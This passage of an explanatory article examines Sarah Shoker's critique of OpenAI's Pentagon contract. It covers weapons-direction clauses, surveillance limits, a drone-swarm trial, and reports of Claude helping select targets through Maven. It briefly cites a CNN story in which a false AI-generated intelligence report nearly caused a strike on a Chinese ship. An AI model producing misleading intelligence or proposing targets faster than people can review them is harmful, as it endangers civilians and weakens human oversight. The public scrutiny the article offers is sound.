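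Shoker saw this statement after posting her essay and added a note about the word "direct". She expected OpenAI to accept its models being part of an autonomous weapon and to look for an exception covering their role.

OpenAI's published contract language supports her suspicion. It allows use for "all lawful purposes", but the system may not "independently direct" autonomous weapons where the law or the department's rules require human control. This restriction might not cover a model that helps to direct a weapon, or directs it under some supervision. Because the Pentagon's directive refers to human judgement, the department's lawyers could also argue that the directive does not require "control".

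OpenAI answers that its technical safeguards would prevent such use in any case. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would have to carry the model on board, which a cloud-only contract does not permit. Astral Codex Ten replies that software in the cloud could steer a weapon remotely, as human drone pilots already do. This seems right, at least when the weapon has a working connection.

They take OpenAI's control of its own safety software more seriously. This control would be a real protection if OpenAI has the right to block a lawful use that crosses one of its red lines. But OpenAI has published no clause granting this right, and The Intercept cites a CNBC report that its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that Hegseth would have the final say over how the Pentagon used the technology.

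Another disagreement became more important after the June memorandum. OpenAI maintains that the contract locks in current laws and policies, so its models must meet today's standards even if the government later loosens them. The published text cites the directive by its 2023 date only in the sentence about testing. The clause on directing weapons refers to department policy without a date. If the Pentagon weakens its directive, the contract may still hold it to the old testing standard, but the limit on directing weapons could weaken too.

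OpenAI and the Pentagon amended the contract on 2 March, after heavy criticism. The amended contract bars intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through the use of commercially bought data, which at least addresses the gap Amodei had described. OpenAI also said that intelligence agencies such as the NSA could not use its services without a new agreement.

A former Pentagon official told The Intercept that limiting the ban to "intentional" surveillance makes it easy to evade, and the outlet made a similar point about the word "deliberate". Brad Carson, a former Army general counsel who co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, did not believe the contract really excluded the NSA. The published amendment did not change the weapons clause, which left Shoker's question about the word "direct" unanswered.

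### The drone-swarm trial

Her best example of an ambiguous rule dates from two weeks before the contract, when Bloomberg reported that a Pentagon trial of drone swarms was using OpenAI's open-source models. According to Shoker, a spokesperson said on 12 February that this use would have to comply with the company's usage policy, which forbids developing weapons.

The model was meant to turn spoken commands into digital ones. Shoker sees two ways to apply the policy. One treats the model as part of the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it and assessing the result, so supplying the model helps to build a weapon. The other considers the model by itself, as only a voice tool. The spokesperson's assurance is compatible with either reading, so the public learns very little from it.

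Shoker prefers the first reading. She sees an autonomous weapon as a whole system, in which the trigger is "the least AIish component". She advises readers to be wary when companies say their technology is not for "offensive" or "kinetic" purposes, meaning physical attack. She recalls that Google called its Maven software "non-offensive" in 2018.

CSIS likewise argues that software which combines sensor data and selects targets is itself a weapon system. But it wants the Pentagon to update its definition to include such software, which suggests that the existing one does not clearly cover it. OpenAI could therefore have held the narrow reading in good faith, and a tool that passes on a commander's order is easier to defend than one that picks targets. OpenAI could also have explained which reading it used.

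The trial also reveals a gap in OpenAI's later defence of its contract. Anyone can download an open-source model and run it on their own machines, where OpenAI's cloud safeguards and cleared staff have no effect. For these models, OpenAI relies mostly on written rules for protection.

### Who pays for the secrecy?

Shoker ends the essay with civilians in conflict zones, who she thinks lose the most. The effects of military AI on them are very difficult to establish because language models are hard to interpret, defence agencies keep secrets and war zones are full of confusion and disinformation. She wants more public information about AI in national security, and does not think private companies should set the ethical standard in matters of life and death.

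That March, while the United States was at war with Iran, she made the argument more concrete on the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab podcast. She said the debate about autonomous weapons missed a more immediate danger, the use of language models in decision-support systems, which help people choose targets. News reports indicated that US forces had used Claude, through the Maven Smart System, to select and prioritise targets, and that they could select 1,000 a day. Shoker doubted that people could check targets properly at that pace. It amounts to about one target every minute and a half around the clock, though how rushed the checks are depends on how many people carry them out.

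She also cited a *New York Times* investigation into a US missile strike that hit a girls' school and killed about 175 people, mostly children. By this account, someone had failed to update a database to show that the building was no longer a legitimate target. The case therefore does not show that a language model caused the deaths, but it fits her worry about speed, because hurried reviewers are less likely to notice an outdated entry.

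Reddie said that Claude mostly did back-office work for the military, and suggested that in targeting it might be little more than a convenient interface to older tools. Shoker replied that nobody outside could tell whether Claude had only retrieved targets that Maven had already found or had combined intelligence from several sources to propose new ones.

She later called the two red lines something of a "red herring" for this reason, and the Department of Defense's directive partly supports her. It excludes autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems," so targeting software may escape its rules if officials classify it as a decision aid. *OpenAI's Human Rights Lead* (Forlini, 2026) cites a September CNN story that the US military nearly targeted a Chinese ship because of a false AI-generated intelligence report. An AI system can contribute to a wrongful attack even when a person makes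 the final decision.

On 11 March, Shoker and Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, appeared on *The Weekly Show with Jon Stewart*. They discussed the use of AI in the strikes on Iran, the Pentagon's relations with Silicon Valley and whether governments can regulate AI during an arms race, according to CNAS's *Silicon Valley Goes to War* (2026).

### Are OpenAI's rules clearer now?

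Shoker told the essay's readers that they were one of the "invisible pressures" on company policy. Such pressure soon failed at Google. Hundreds of its employees signed a public letter that spring against giving the Pentagon classified access to its models, but Google accepted the "all lawful uses" language anyway. In 2018, though, a staff protest had led Google to let its Maven contract lapse. On the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab podcast, Shoker suggested that tech workers had become more careful about speaking up and their employers less willing to listen.

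OpenAI responded to some of the concern in June 2026 by hiring Sarah Yager as its first human rights and responsible deployment lead, with a focus on military uses. She told a conference in October that what armies might do with AI in targeting "keeps me up at night", Forlini reports. She had brought in international experts to test the models with questions about high-stakes situations, and engineers adjusted the models in response. Yager said this had never been done before. But OpenAI's credits for GPT-4 list Shoker for red teaming on international humanitarian law three years earlier, so Yager may have meant something narrower.

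The approval requirement in OpenAI's November 2026 usage policy makes the procedure clearer than it was in February. But if another drone-swarm trial came up, an outsider who read the policy would still not know whether a voice tool counts as part of a weapon, or whether OpenAI had granted one of its case-by-case exceptions.
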